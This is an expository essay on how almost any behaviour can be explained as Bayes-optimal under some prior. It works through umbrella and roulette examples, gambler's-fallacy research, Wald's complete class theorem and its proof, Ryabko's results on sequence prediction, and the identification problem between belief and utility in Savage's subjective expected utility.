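# Any behaviour can be rationalized by some choice of prior beliefs

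## What it means to explain behaviour by a prior

Decision theorists, economists and many psychologists explain a person's behaviour by what the person believes and wants. A woman carries an umbrella, for example, because she expects rain and dislikes getting wet. An observer sees only the umbrella and has to infer the belief and the dislike. Other combinations of belief and desire would explain her behaviour just as well. Perhaps she thinks rain is unlikely but would hate to be caught in it.

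If an observer is free to attribute any beliefs to a person, almost anything she does can be explained as the best choice given those beliefs, and an apparent mistake in reasoning can be explained as sound reasoning from false beliefs. Researchers have proved versions of this in several fields. In statistics, Abraham Wald's theorem shows that undominated decision rules are optimal under some prior. In economics, recent work redescribes biased judgement as false belief about evidence. These versions differ in how much the observer may choose freely, so the parts of such an explanation need separate names.

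### One small decision

In the umbrella example, the *state* is whether it will rain, which matters to the woman but which she does not know. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to each state before she sees any evidence, say 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather. She also owns a barometer, which falls before 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. These probabilities make up the *signal process*.

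When the barometer falls, she updates by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the prior of each state by the chance of the evidence in that state, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for rain and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for dry weather, and then divides each result by their total, 0.38. Her *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, is about 0.63 for rain. A steady barometer would have lowered her probability of rain to about 0.10.

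Her *utility function* assigns a number to each combination of action and state. Suppose the number is −1 for carrying the umbrella in any weather, −3 for walking in the rain without it, and 0 for walking without it when it is dry. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by her probabilities. This is −1 for carrying the umbrella and −3 times the probability of rain for leaving it at home, so she does best to carry it whenever she thinks rain is more than one-third likely. Her best *policy*, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history of evidence, is therefore to carry the umbrella when the barometer falls and leave it at home otherwise. This policy is *Bayes-optimal*, which means that no other policy has higher expected utility under her prior and signal process.

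To *rationalize* behaviour, an observer works backwards from it to find beliefs, and a utility function if that is also free to vary, under which the behaviour is Bayes-optimal. If the observer accepts the costs above and the barometer's true record, only the prior is left to choose. Any prior for rain above two-thirds explains why the woman carries the umbrella every day, and any prior below one-ninth explains why she never carries it. But no prior explains why she would carry it only when the barometer is *steady*. A falling barometer makes rain more likely unless she is already certain whether it will rain, so the umbrella can't be worth carrying on steady days and not on falling ones. If the observer may also choose what she believes about the barometer, this behaviour can be explained by supposing she thinks it falls before dry weather.

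Even then, some behaviour cannot be rationalized. Suppose she carries an umbrella frame with no cloth on it. It takes effort to carry and doesn't keep her dry, so she would be better off without it whether or not it rains, and no belief about the weather can rationalize carrying it. Decision theorists call such an act *strictly dominated*.

In the observer's second explanation, the woman who reads her barometer backwards has a *false belief*. The signal process she believes in does not match the world, but she reasons correctly from it. A *bias*, by contrast, is a systematic departure from correct updating or from choosing the best action given one's beliefs. A woman with a bias might know the barometer's record and still update in the wrong direction, and an observer across the street would see her behave the same way as the woman with the false belief.

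### Five reds in a row

*Biases in casino betting* (Sundali and Croson, 2006) defines the gambler's fallacy as an incorrect belief that independent outcomes tend to reverse, so that after three reds in roulette, black is "due". Suppose a gambler has just watched five reds and bets on black at even odds, so he wins as much as he stakes if black comes up. We can ignore the green zero for now.

On one account the gambler is biased, because he misjudges the spins despite having every means of knowing they are independent. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced the error to what they called the law of small numbers, the expectation that even a short run will show the proportions of a long one.

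On another account, he has made no error of reasoning. Before play began, he gave even odds to the wheel being fair, with each colour at 0.5 on every spin, or being a switching wheel, which changes colour from one spin to the next with probability 0.7. The first red was equally likely on both wheels, so only the four repeats after it help distinguish the wheels. A fair wheel repeats four times with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and a switching wheel with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. His posterior probability for the switching wheel is therefore 0.0081/(0.0081 + 0.0625), or about 0.115. Averaging over the two wheels gives black a probability of 0.115 × 0.7 + 0.885 × 0.5, or about 0.523, so he is right to bet on black given his prior.

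The same arithmetic gives his position after other runs:

| Reds in a row | Posterior on the switching wheel | Probability of black next | Expected gain per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.575 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.265 | 0.553 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.523 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.502 | 0.004 |

Each further red is evidence against the hypothesis that the wheel tends to switch colours, so the gambler's confidence in black falls as the run grows. He still thinks black is more likely than red, which is enough for him to bet on it at even odds. An observer who sees only even-odds bets sees him bet on black after one red and after ten, and can't tell that his confidence has fallen.

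We could test this by offering him a ticket that pays 1 if black comes up. He should pay up to 0.523 for it after five reds, but only 0.502 after ten. A gambler who was certain from the start that the wheel switches would pay up to 0.7 both times, because evidence cannot change a prior of one. A gambler who knows that the wheel is fair would pay up to 0.5. He might also bet on black at even odds, since he would lose nothing on average. A single bet on black therefore does not even show that the bettor has a false belief.

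If the biased gambler's feeling that black is due grows with the run, he would pay more after ten reds than after five. That pattern rules out the even prior over a fair and a switching wheel, but not every prior. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) describes a model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which the observer updates correctly but imagines the outcomes as draws without replacement from a small urn. If the urn starts with ten red and ten black balls, the chance of black is 10/15 after five reds, and black is certain after ten. So varied prices and longer records can separate accounts specified in advance, but someone who may revise the attributed beliefs after seeing the prices can usually find some that fit.

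### What the records of real gamblers contain

Field data tend to come in the uninformative form. Sundali and Croson used 18 hours of security video of one roulette table in Reno, covering 904 spins. From the overhead footage, they could code which numbers each player bet on but could not count the chips. The casino also kept them from approaching the players, so they had no record of stakes or stated beliefs.

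Experimenters can ask people for both a choice and a probability, and the two do not always agree. In *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) ran five experiments with a total of 750 people, using sequences of coloured balls. They found the gambler's fallacy when people predicted the next colour, but not when people gave probabilities for truly independent sequences. They also could not reconstruct the predictions by sampling from the probabilities, and concluded that the fallacy arises when people decide. If that is right, a prior over wheels is the wrong kind of explanation, because people's beliefs are roughly correct and the error occurs between belief and choice.

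Two reanalyses have since disputed this. van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results and agreed that the two kinds of answer differ, but they found strong evidence of the fallacy in both, growing stronger as the streak got longer. *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* also finds the fallacy in the probability judgements, and reports that a descendant of Rabin's model accounts for both kinds of answer reasonably well. The disagreement seems to be about how to analyse one set of data, and the reanalyses appear more convincing on whether the fallacy is present.

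A lean that strengthens as the run continues counts against the prior in the table, which implies that the lean fades from the second red onwards. A famous anecdote also counts against it. At Monte Carlo in 1913 black came up 26 times in a row, and, as the University of Colorado retells it, players began betting heavily on red after about 15. A gambler with the even prior would have been keen to bet on red at the start of the run but nearly indifferent by then, when he would have put the chance of red at about 0.5002.

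Other behaviour is hard to explain by a belief about the wheel alone. Mossbridge, Roney and Suzuki (2017), in *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that a run of one outcome did not produce the fallacy by itself, but did when combined with a series of failed guesses. An observer could still fit this behaviour by supposing that people believe the device responds to their guesses. Such a fit is easy to find when nobody has said in advance which states are allowed.

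### What the observer may choose

Four things settle how much an observer can explain away. Any of them may be fixed, by assumption or by measurement, or left free.

- The utility function. If it is free without limit, rationalizing is trivial: an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes acts optimally whatever it does.
- The prior over states. This includes the choice of which states count as possible, as when the observer adds a switching wheel to the fair one.
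- The believed signal process. The observer may require the agent to know the true chances of the evidence in each state, or may let the agent be wrong about them.
- The amount of behaviour seen. It may be one choice, a series of choices at different prices, or a whole policy.

Whether a prior rationalizes a bet also depends on the gambler's utility. Suppose we restore the two green pockets of an American wheel and the gambler knows about them. The probability he assigns to black after five reds drops from 0.523 to about 0.495, so the even-odds bet loses money on average. The even prior no longer rationalizes his bet if the observer assumes he cares only about money, but it does if the observer allows that he also enjoys playing.

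The same mistake can also be attributed to either the prior or the signal process. The gambler who is certain of the switching wheel has a prior of one on a false state. He could equally be described as knowing that the wheel is ordinary but being wrong about how ordinary wheels behave. His bets are the same either way, so a theorem that lets only the prior vary may cover as much behaviour as one that lets the signal process vary, if its states are rich enough.

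The amount of behaviour to be explained also matters, as with the woman who carries her umbrella only on steady days. If the observer sees her on one steady day with the umbrella, a prior above two-thirds rationalizes her behaviour. If the observer sees her on one falling day without it, the prior must be below one-ninth. With the costs and the barometer's record fixed, a prior can explain either day alone, but no single prior explains both. The strength of the claim that any behaviour can be rationalized therefore depends on these four choices.

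### Some prior, a reasonable prior, the agent's prior

People who argue about such explanations often switch between three claims. The weakest is that some prior fits the behaviour, which is a mathematical claim about existence. The roulette table above establishes it for a bet on black after five reds.

The claim that a reasonable prior fits a behaviour is stronger than the claim that some prior does. The philosopher Kevin Dorst defends the stronger claim in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024). He calls models such as Rabin's "error-optimal" because they assume an unexplained mistake and derive the best behaviour given that mistake, which explains what people do without justifying it. His own agents start with equal confidence that a process is switchy, steady or sticky, where a sticky process tends to continue its streaks. They then watch a process that is in fact steady, and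 they lose confidence in the sticky hypothesis faster than in the switchy one. This happens because, in his versions of the switchy and sticky processes, the chance of a switch moves further from 50 per cent as a streak grows. A switchy process keeps ending its streaks, so the chance returns to near 50 per cent, while a sticky process prolongs them and the chance stays far from 50 per cent. The sticky process is therefore easier to tell from a steady one. In Dorst's shorter essay of the same name, agents start with 25 per cent confidence in switchy, 50 in steady and 25 in sticky, and after 50 outcomes they have 14, 83 and 3 per cent. They still expect a switch with probability 51.4 per cent.

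These agents also match people better than the two-wheel gambler does on long runs. In one of Dorst's simulations, the average probability they give to a streak continuing falls from 48.8 per cent after one outcome to 47.7 after three, then rises to 61.8 after eight, as the streak becomes evidence for the sticky process. Dorst cites experiments in which people's expectations also fall and then rise as a streak grows.

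Dorst defends the prior by arguing that few people are entitled to be certain in advance that a device's outcomes are independent. Roulette wheels have had subtle biases, and a coin tossed and caught in the hand lands about 51 per cent of the time on the side that began face up. But the result depends on how the processes are specified, and Dorst grants in a reply to critics that it disappears if the switchy process switches with the same 60 per cent chance after every streak and the sticky one is its mirror image. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* objects that if somebody really chose among the three processes at random with equal chances, the agents' answers would be the best possible ones, and there would be no fallacy to explain. Whether a prior is reasonable depends on which processes the agent is likely to meet, and this cannot be determined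 from the bets.

The strongest claim is that the agent really holds the prior, and the prior's fit to the behaviour gives little support for that claim. *When Rituals Fail* examines why people keep believing in rituals that do not work. It shows that a believer with a strong enough prior should lower it only slightly after each failure, which matches what ethnographers report. This match does not establish that human minds work this way, so the paper addresses that question separately, using evolutionary arguments. Rao and Hastie complain that the law of small numbers, in both its original form and Rabin's version, describes patterns after researchers have seen them. They object that it does not specify people's mental models beforehand or give definite predictions for a new kind of device.

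Asking each person many different questions about the same data helps to separate biases from rational alternatives, which is why Benjamin, Moore and Rabin did so in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*. Changing the evidence should help more, because a belief someone really holds should respond to it. Dorst proposes telling people that an experimenter searched a very long record and picked out a streak. Long records contain long streaks whatever the process, so a streak chosen this way is weak evidence that the process is sticky. People who hold his prior should therefore keep expecting a switch for longer than people who watched the same streak happen.

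## Wald's theorem that undominated rules are optimal under some prior, 1939–1950

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, proved that any behaviour in a large class can be rationalized by some prior. He was trying to compare statistical procedures without assuming a prior.

Statisticians had mostly tested hypotheses and estimated quantities. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) treats both tasks as cases of one general problem. Someone has to choose among several acts, the best act depends on an unknown state of the world, and observations give some information about that state. For example, a factory inspector has to accept or reject a batch of goods after testing only a sample, without knowing what proportion of the batch is defective. A *decision rule* is a policy for choosing an act based on the observations, which may involve tossing a coin to decide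 between two acts.

Wald measured outcomes by losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its average loss when that state is true, including the cost of observation. The rule's *risk function* gives its risk in every state, and Wald proposed to judge a rule by this function alone. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no available rule dominates it.

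In one of Wald's examples, a statistician takes nine measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and must decide whether the mean is below zero. She could use the average of the nine or their median. If the true mean is 0.5, the average gives the wrong answer about 6.7 per cent of the time and the median about 11 per cent. The average does at least as well for every other value of the mean, so she can reject the median without any opinion about which values are likely.

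Most pairs of rules can't be ranked this way, because each has the lower risk in some states. With a prior, she could pick the Bayes-optimal rule, the one with the lowest average risk. Statisticians call it a *Bayes rule* for that prior (different from the updating formula of the same name). But Wald thought that in many problems "the existence of an a priori distribution cannot be postulated", and that where a prior does exist the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He used priors mainly because they helped with the mathematics.

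Wald credits the statistician Erich Lehmann with the idea of a *complete class*, a set of rules such that every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. A statistician who has found a complete class can ignore the rules outside it. Wald outlined his general theory in 1939, and in the following decade he showed that the Bayes rules for all possible priors form such a class under fairly weak conditions. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) contains an early version of this result, in which for any rule outside the set of Bayes rules there is one inside it whose risk is no greater in any state.

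This is the complete class theorem. If every rule that is not a Bayes rule is dominated by another, then any admissible (undominated) rule must be a Bayes rule for some prior. The losses and the true signal process are fixed, the observer sees the whole policy, and only the prior is free to vary.

### Four ways to carry an umbrella

The umbrella example, with new numbers, illustrates this. The woman now looks at the sky instead of a barometer. Clouds appear with probability 0.8 before rain and 0.3 before sun. Her loss is 1 if she carries the umbrella, whatever the weather, 4 if she walks in the rain without it, and 0 if she walks in the sun without it.

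Leaving coin tosses aside, she has four possible rules. If she carries the umbrella only when it is cloudy, she has it on 80 per cent of the days that turn out rainy, and her risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. She carries it needlessly on 30 per cent of the days that turn out sunny, for a risk of 0.3. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Rule | Risk if it rains | Risk if it is sunny | Prior for rain that makes the rule best |
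|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 | above 0.54 |
| Carry if cloudy | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Never carry | 4 | 0 | below 0.11 |
| Carry if clear | 3.4 | 0.7 | none |

The last column comes from comparing the rules' average risks, where *p* is her prior probability of rain. Carrying if cloudy has an average risk of 1.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is 0.3 + 1.3*p*. Always carrying has an average risk of 1, and never carrying has 4*p*. Carrying if cloudy has the smallest average risk when *p* is between 1/9 and 7/13 (about 0.11 and 0.54). Always carrying is best above that range, and never carrying is best below it.

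Carrying an umbrella only when the sky is clear is worse than carrying one only when it is cloudy, whether it rains or not. The clear-sky rule's average risk is 0.7 + 2.7*p*, which exceeds that of the cloudy rule by at least 0.4 for every *p*, so it is not optimal under any prior over rain and sun.

Wald gives another way to see this for problems with two states. Clouds are 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely before rain as before sun, and a clear sky is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, times as likely. Every Bayes rule has a cutoff for this ratio, above which the decision-maker acts as if the first state, here rain, were true. A low cutoff means always carrying an umbrella, a high one means never carrying it, and one in between means carrying it only when it is cloudy. Carrying it only on clear days doesn't correspond to any cutoff. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already shown that rules with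 a positive, finite cutoff are admissible. Wald's theorem adds the converse, that every admissible rule has this form.

### From a rule to its prior

Wald derived his theorem from an extension of John von Neumann's theory of games, in which the experimenter plays against Nature. A shorter geometric proof works when there are finitely many states, acts and observations. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents it roughly as follows.

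1. Represent each rule by a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states. The umbrella problem has two states, so its rules are points on a flat sheet, with the risk in rain measured across and the risk in sun measured upwards. Tossing a fair coin between two rules gives the point halfway between them. Always carrying is at (1, 1) and never carrying at (4, 0), so a coin toss between them gives (2.5, 0.5). Other odds give the other points on the line joining them. The set of achievable risks therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which is what it means for a set to be *convex*. Here it is a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners.

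2. Take an admissible rule and mark off every point that would improve on it, meaning every point that is no higher in any coordinate and lower in at least one. On the sheet this is the region below and to the left. None of these points is achievable, because an achievable one would dominate the rule. So the admissible rule lies on the lower-left boundary of the achievable set.

3. The achievable set and the region of improvements are both convex and do not overlap. A standard theorem of geometry then provides a straight line that separates them (a plane if there are three states, and a *hyperplane* if there are more). The region of improvements comes arbitrarily close to the admissible rule, so the line must pass through that rule's point.

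4. A line has a direction perpendicular to it, and a list of numbers, one for each state, describes that direction. This list is the *normal vector*. If we weight the risks by these numbers and add them up, every achievable rule has a total at least as large as the admissible rule's, and every point in the region of improvements has a total no larger. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, we could lower the risk in that state further and further without leaving the region of improvements, and the total would grow without limit.

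5. Divide the weights by their sum. They are now non-negative and add up to 1, so they are probabilities. The admissible rule has the lowest average risk under them, and they are the prior we were looking for.

The same construction gives the numbers in the table. Two edges of the parallelogram meet at the point for carrying if cloudy, (1.6, 0.3). One runs to (1, 1) and has the normal vector (0.7, 0.6), or (0.54, 0.46) after dividing by the sum of its entries. The other runs to (4, 0) and has the normal vector (0.3, 2.4), or (0.11, 0.89). A line through the corner can take any slope between those of the two edges without cutting into the set, and each slope corresponds to a different prior. Even an observer who sees the whole policy therefore learns only a range for the woman's prior.

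If she carries the umbrella on cloudy days and tosses a coin on clear ones, only one prior makes her rule optimal. Her risks are (1.3, 0.65), a point in the middle of an edge, where only one line touches the set. Her prior probability of rain must therefore be 7/13. Her probability of rain on a clear day is then 1/4, which leaves her indifferent about carrying the umbrella.

The proof also uses coin tosses. Demski imagines three acts and two possible worlds, with payoffs this time in utilities. A safe act is worth 2 in both worlds, one risky act is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and the other risky act is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither risky act dominates the safe one, yet no prior makes the safe act best. Choosing between the two risky acts by a coin toss has an expected value of 5.5 in each world, so it does dominate the safe act. If we didn't count such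 mixtures as available alternatives, some undominated behaviour would not be optimal under any prior.

### Letting the agent be wrong about the clouds

So far we have assumed that the woman knows how clouds relate to rain. Suppose instead that she believes clouds have probability 0.2 before rain and 0.7 before sun. She then believes a clear sky has probability 0.8 before rain and 0.3 before sun, which are the true probabilities for clouds. She calculates that carrying if clear has an expected risk of 1.6 in rain and 0.3 in sun, and the rule is best for her if her prior probability of rain is between about 0.11 and 0.54.

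With a prior of 0.3, for example, she thinks rain has a probability of 0.53 after a clear sky and 0.11 after a cloudy one. She should carry the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above one-quarter, so her behaviour is right given her beliefs. She expects an average loss of 0.69 a day. If it does rain on 30 per cent of days, her actual average loss is 1.51, which is more than if she ignored the sky and always carried the umbrella.

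The same method works for many decisions besides carrying an umbrella. For each observation, we choose any posterior under which the act we saw is best. We then choose how often the agent expects each observation. The average of the posteriors, weighted by these frequencies, is the prior, and working backwards through Bayes' rule gives the signal process the agent believes in. In the example, the woman expects clear skies 45 per cent of the time, so her prior is 0.45 × 0.53 + 0.55 × 0.11, or 0.3.

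This lets us rationalize nearly any rule, not just the undominated ones. Each act only has to be best under *some* belief about the weather, and the acts chosen after different observations no longer have to be consistent with each other. The umbrella frame without cloth is still not best under any belief, and Pearce's lemma in economics gives the exact condition that separates such acts from those that can be rationalized.

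An observer can get the same freedom by dividing the states more finely. Demski suggests treating observation errors as part of the world, so that "zero degrees with a thermometer showing one" is a different state from "zero degrees with a thermometer showing zero". The umbrella problem then has four states: rain after clouds, rain after a clear sky, sun after clouds and sun after a clear sky. In that order, carrying if clear has losses of 4, 1, 0 and 1, while carrying if cloudy has losses of 1, 4, 1 and 0.

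Neither rule dominates the other any more. A prior of 0.06, 0.24, 0.49 and 0.21 on the four states makes the rule of carrying if clear optimal. This prior combines the same two false beliefs as before. Whether a rule is dominated therefore depends on which states the observer distinguishes. With enough states, requiring a rule to be undominated can exclude no rules at all. For the idealized agent AIXI, for example, every policy is undominated.

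### Zero weights and infinite problems

The theorem shows that every admissible rule is optimal under some prior, but a dominated rule can also be optimal under some prior. Suppose the woman can also leave her umbrella at home and wear suede shoes, which rain would ruin. Her loss is then 5 in rain and 0 in sun. If she leaves the umbrella but wears ordinary shoes, her loss is 4 in rain and 0 in sun, so this choice dominates the suede shoes. But if she is certain of sun, both choices have an expected loss of zero, and wearing the suede shoes is optimal.

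This can only happen when the prior gives some state zero weight. If every state has positive weight, a rule that lowers the risk in one state and raises it in none also lowers the average risk, so a dominated rule can't have the lowest average. In *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) studied which rules remain when the dominated ones are removed, for finitely many distributions and decisions.

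When there are infinitely many states, an admissible rule may not be optimal under any prior. For example, a statistician takes one measurement, normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown quantity, and reports it as her estimate. If her loss is the squared error, her risk is 1 whatever the quantity is. No rule dominates hers, but no prior makes it optimal, because with any prior she would adjust the measurement towards the values she expected.

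Some priors nearly justify reporting the measurement itself. If she begins with a normal prior centred on zero with variance *v*, her best estimate is the measurement multiplied by *v*/(*v* + 1), and her average risk is also *v*/(*v* + 1). As *v* grows, the estimate approaches the measurement and the average risk approaches that of reporting it. Wald calls a rule a Bayes solution *in the wide sense* if, along some sequence of priors, the gap between its average risk and the lowest possible average risk shrinks to zero. He proved that these rules form a complete class under very general conditions, but needed further restrictions to prove the same for rules that are optimal under a single prior. Even the wide-sense result fails in some problems. If a more extreme act always has a lower loss, every rule is dominated by another, so none is admissible.

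### Predicting a sequence that never ends

Daniil Ryabko has studied what happens to the theorem when the agent must make forecasts indefinitely. A forecaster watches a sequence of symbols and gives probabilities for each new one before it appears. A *model set* contains the processes that might be generating the sequence. A Bayesian predictor uses a prior to assign weights to these processes, forecasts with their weighted mixture, and updates the weights as symbols arrive. Ryabko measures loss as the expected logarithm, in bits, of the ratio of the probability the true process gave the sequence to the probability the forecaster gave it.

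Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, proves that for any model set and any predictor, some Bayesian predictor over the set does nearly as well on every process in it. After *n* symbols, its total loss exceeds the original predictor's by at most 8 log₂ *n* plus a smaller term. For a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. Unlike Wald's theorem, Ryabko's result needs no conditions on the set of states, but it covers only one measure of loss.

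The prior that matches a forecaster's performance can be very different from what the forecaster believes. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, considers all sequences of 0s and 1s in which one-third of the symbols are 1s in the long run. A forecaster who treats each symbol as the toss of a coin with a one-third chance of giving a 1 loses about 0.92 bits per symbol on these sequences, and nobody can guarantee a lower long-run loss on all of them. Ryabko constructs a Bayesian predictor that does equally well in the long run, although every process in its prior is deterministic. From long-run loss alone, an observer could not distinguish a forecaster who thinks the symbols are random from one who thinks the sequence is fixed but doesn't know which one it is.

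These results assume that the true process belongs to the model set. If it may lie outside, the natural aim is to predict about as well as the best member of the set. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs a set for which no prior over its members achieves this. The construction starts with the same biased coin and its typical sequences. For each sequence, it defines a process that behaves like the coin as long as the data follow that sequence, and produces a fixed symbol forever after the first departure.

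Each of these processes gives its own sequence a probability of only about 2 to the power −0.92*n* for the first *n* symbols. A Bayesian predictor also has to divide its prior among uncountably many processes, and the share belonging to those that still agree with the data shrinks at about the same rate. The predictor's probability for the data is about the product of these two numbers, so on typical sequences it loses about 1.84 bits per symbol, while a forecaster who uses the coin loses 0.92. Even random guessing among the three symbols in Ryabko's formal example would lose only 1.58.

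The forecaster who uses the coin is also a Bayesian, with a prior that puts all its weight on the coin, a process outside the model set. No prior over the given set explains these forecasts, but an observer who may add processes can trivially explain any forecaster, because the forecaster's probabilities define a process on which a prior can put all its weight. Ryabko advises statisticians to choose a model set large enough to include whatever generates the data. This is sensible advice for prediction, but an observer who follows it when explaining someone else's behaviour can rationalize more behaviour.

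### Does the theorem recommend having a prior?

Some people have read the theorem as a reason to be a Bayesian. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. Demski goes further and proposes the theorem as a foundation for expected utility.

Demski objects to the usual foundations. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A person whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept one if she bets according to them. A *money pump* exploits someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry, by charging her for each exchange. He says both arguments restrict people's real decisions because of what would happen in imaginary games. Belief is also not the same as willingness to bet. A complete class argument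 instead shows that another rule would serve the person at least as well however the world turns out, so it relies only on consequences she already cares about.

A foundation for probability shouldn't assume probabilities, so Demski tries to remove them. He gets rid of the signal process by making observations part of the state, as in the thermometer example. He then replaces numerical losses with a ranking of outcomes within each state, and treats the coin tosses as further facts about the world, though he only sketches this last step. The first step also weakens the conclusion, because it can permit a rule that the theorem had excluded, as in the umbrella example.

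In the comments, Jessica Taylor found an error in the original claim that admissible rules are the ones that are optimal under a *non-dogmatic* prior, one that gives every state positive weight. In her counterexample, a forecaster gives a probability that a coin will land heads, and the loss is the squared distance between that probability and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Always answering 0 is admissible, since no other answer does as well when the coin lands tails. But anyone who gives heads a positive probability should report that probability, so 0 is the best answer only under a prior that gives heads zero probability.

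Demski agreed that he had overlooked the case where the separating line is parallel to an axis, which gives one of the states a weight of zero, and he edited the essay. He suspected that his claim might still hold for finitely many acts. It does if the observations are finite too, because the achievable set then has flat faces and a line through an admissible point can always be tilted away from the axes. The corrected essay is slightly wrong in the other direction, since it now says that a rule is admissible *if and only if* it is optimal under some prior. The suede shoes are optimal under some prior but not admissible.

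Taylor's other, more serious objection was a response to Demski's point that the same geometry applies to groups, with people in place of states and each person's weight in place of a probability. Any outcome that can't be improved for one member without harming another then maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Taylor replied that this is "a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure". Two people might reach such an outcome by Nash bargaining, which does not begin with weights, and an observer could work out suitable weights afterwards. She added that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski said he basically agreed, and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory would come out of it.

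Wald's own work contains an example of what she meant. When no prior is available, he thought it reasonable to use a *minimax* rule, which makes the worst risk as small as possible. In the umbrella problem this means always carrying the umbrella, because the risk is then 1 in either state and every other rule has a higher risk in rain. A cautious woman could choose this rule without considering how likely rain is. By the theorem, an observer can still describe her as giving rain a probability of 0.6, or 0.9. Either description correctly predicts what she does in this problem, but it may fail if the losses change.

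The theorem is also a poor guide for someone who has yet to choose a rule. Where it rains three days in four, never carrying an umbrella gives an average loss of 3 a day, and carrying one only when the sky is clear gives about 2.7. The second rule does better even though it is dominated and the first is admissible. It is dominated because carrying an umbrella when it is cloudy would be better still, which a person can see from the table of risks alone. To choose among the three admissible rules, she needs a prior or some other principle, such as minimax. Demski accepts that the argument establishes only "some" prior, and says that realistic agents have further reasons to spread their probabilities widely, but those reasons have to come from outside the theorem.

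## What economists found that expected utility rules out, 1984–2005

Wald's theorem takes a person's losses as given, but economists rarely know them. They see what people buy, bet on and insure against, and have to infer both beliefs and utilities from those choices. The standard theory of how to do this comes from Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage listed axioms for preferences among bets and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks bets by expected utility under some prior, and that only one prior fits those preferences. Economists call the theory *subjective expected utility* because the probabilities are the person's own.

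His method for finding the prior works roughly as follows. We offer the woman with the umbrella a prize if it rains tomorrow, or the same prize if ten tosses of a coin give a result on a list. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible results, and she doesn't mind which ones are on the list, so she must think them equally likely. Suppose she prefers the rain bet when the list has 614 results and the coin bet when it has 615. Her probability of rain then lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, which is about 0.6. A longer series of tosses would narrow the range.

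This requires far more than a record of what she does. Savage's axioms apply to preferences between any two acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state, and some acts are impossible, such as one that leaves her soaked by rain on a dry day. It must also be possible to divide the states into events as unlikely as we like, which is why the coin is useful. The prize must also be worth the same to her in rain as in dry weather, and her choices among bets cannot confirm that.

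### When money is worth more in the rain

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains, and at a price of 0.6 she doesn't mind whether she buys it or not. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. But perhaps she sells ice cream and earns so little on rainy days that money is worth 3.5 times as much to her then. The ticket gains her 0.4 if it rains and loses her 0.6 if it doesn't. If she thinks rain is only 30 per cent likely, her expected gain is 0.3 × 3.5 × 0.4 = 0.42 and her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so she is again indifferent. Many other pairs of belief and need give the same price:

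| Her probability of rain | Value of money in rain, relative to dry weather |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 |

More bets would not help the observer choose between these rows. If we halve a state's weight and double every utility in it, each product of probability and utility stays the same, and so does her ranking of every pair of acts. In *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, Drèze (2018) notes that only the products of probabilities and utility scales matter to decisions in the standard models, so choices do not identify the two separately.

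Savage's coin test has the same problem. For the ice-cream seller, the prize on rain is worth 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05. A coin bet with probability *q* pays in either weather, so it is worth *q* × (1.05 + 0.7), and the two are equal when *q* is 0.6. Her choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so his theorem assigns her a prior of 0.6 for rain, although she believes 0.3. The axioms exclude people whose ranking of outcomes changes with the state, such as someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and the reverse in the sun, but they allow the stakes to change if the ranking stays the same. Savage's prior is therefore unique only if we assume that prizes keep their value from state to state.

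This also matters outside the theory. Someone who pays a high premium for health insurance may expect to fall ill, or may expect to need money badly if she does. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler pointed out in 1988 that the same difficulty arises when experts are rewarded for giving accurate probabilities but already have a stake in the event.

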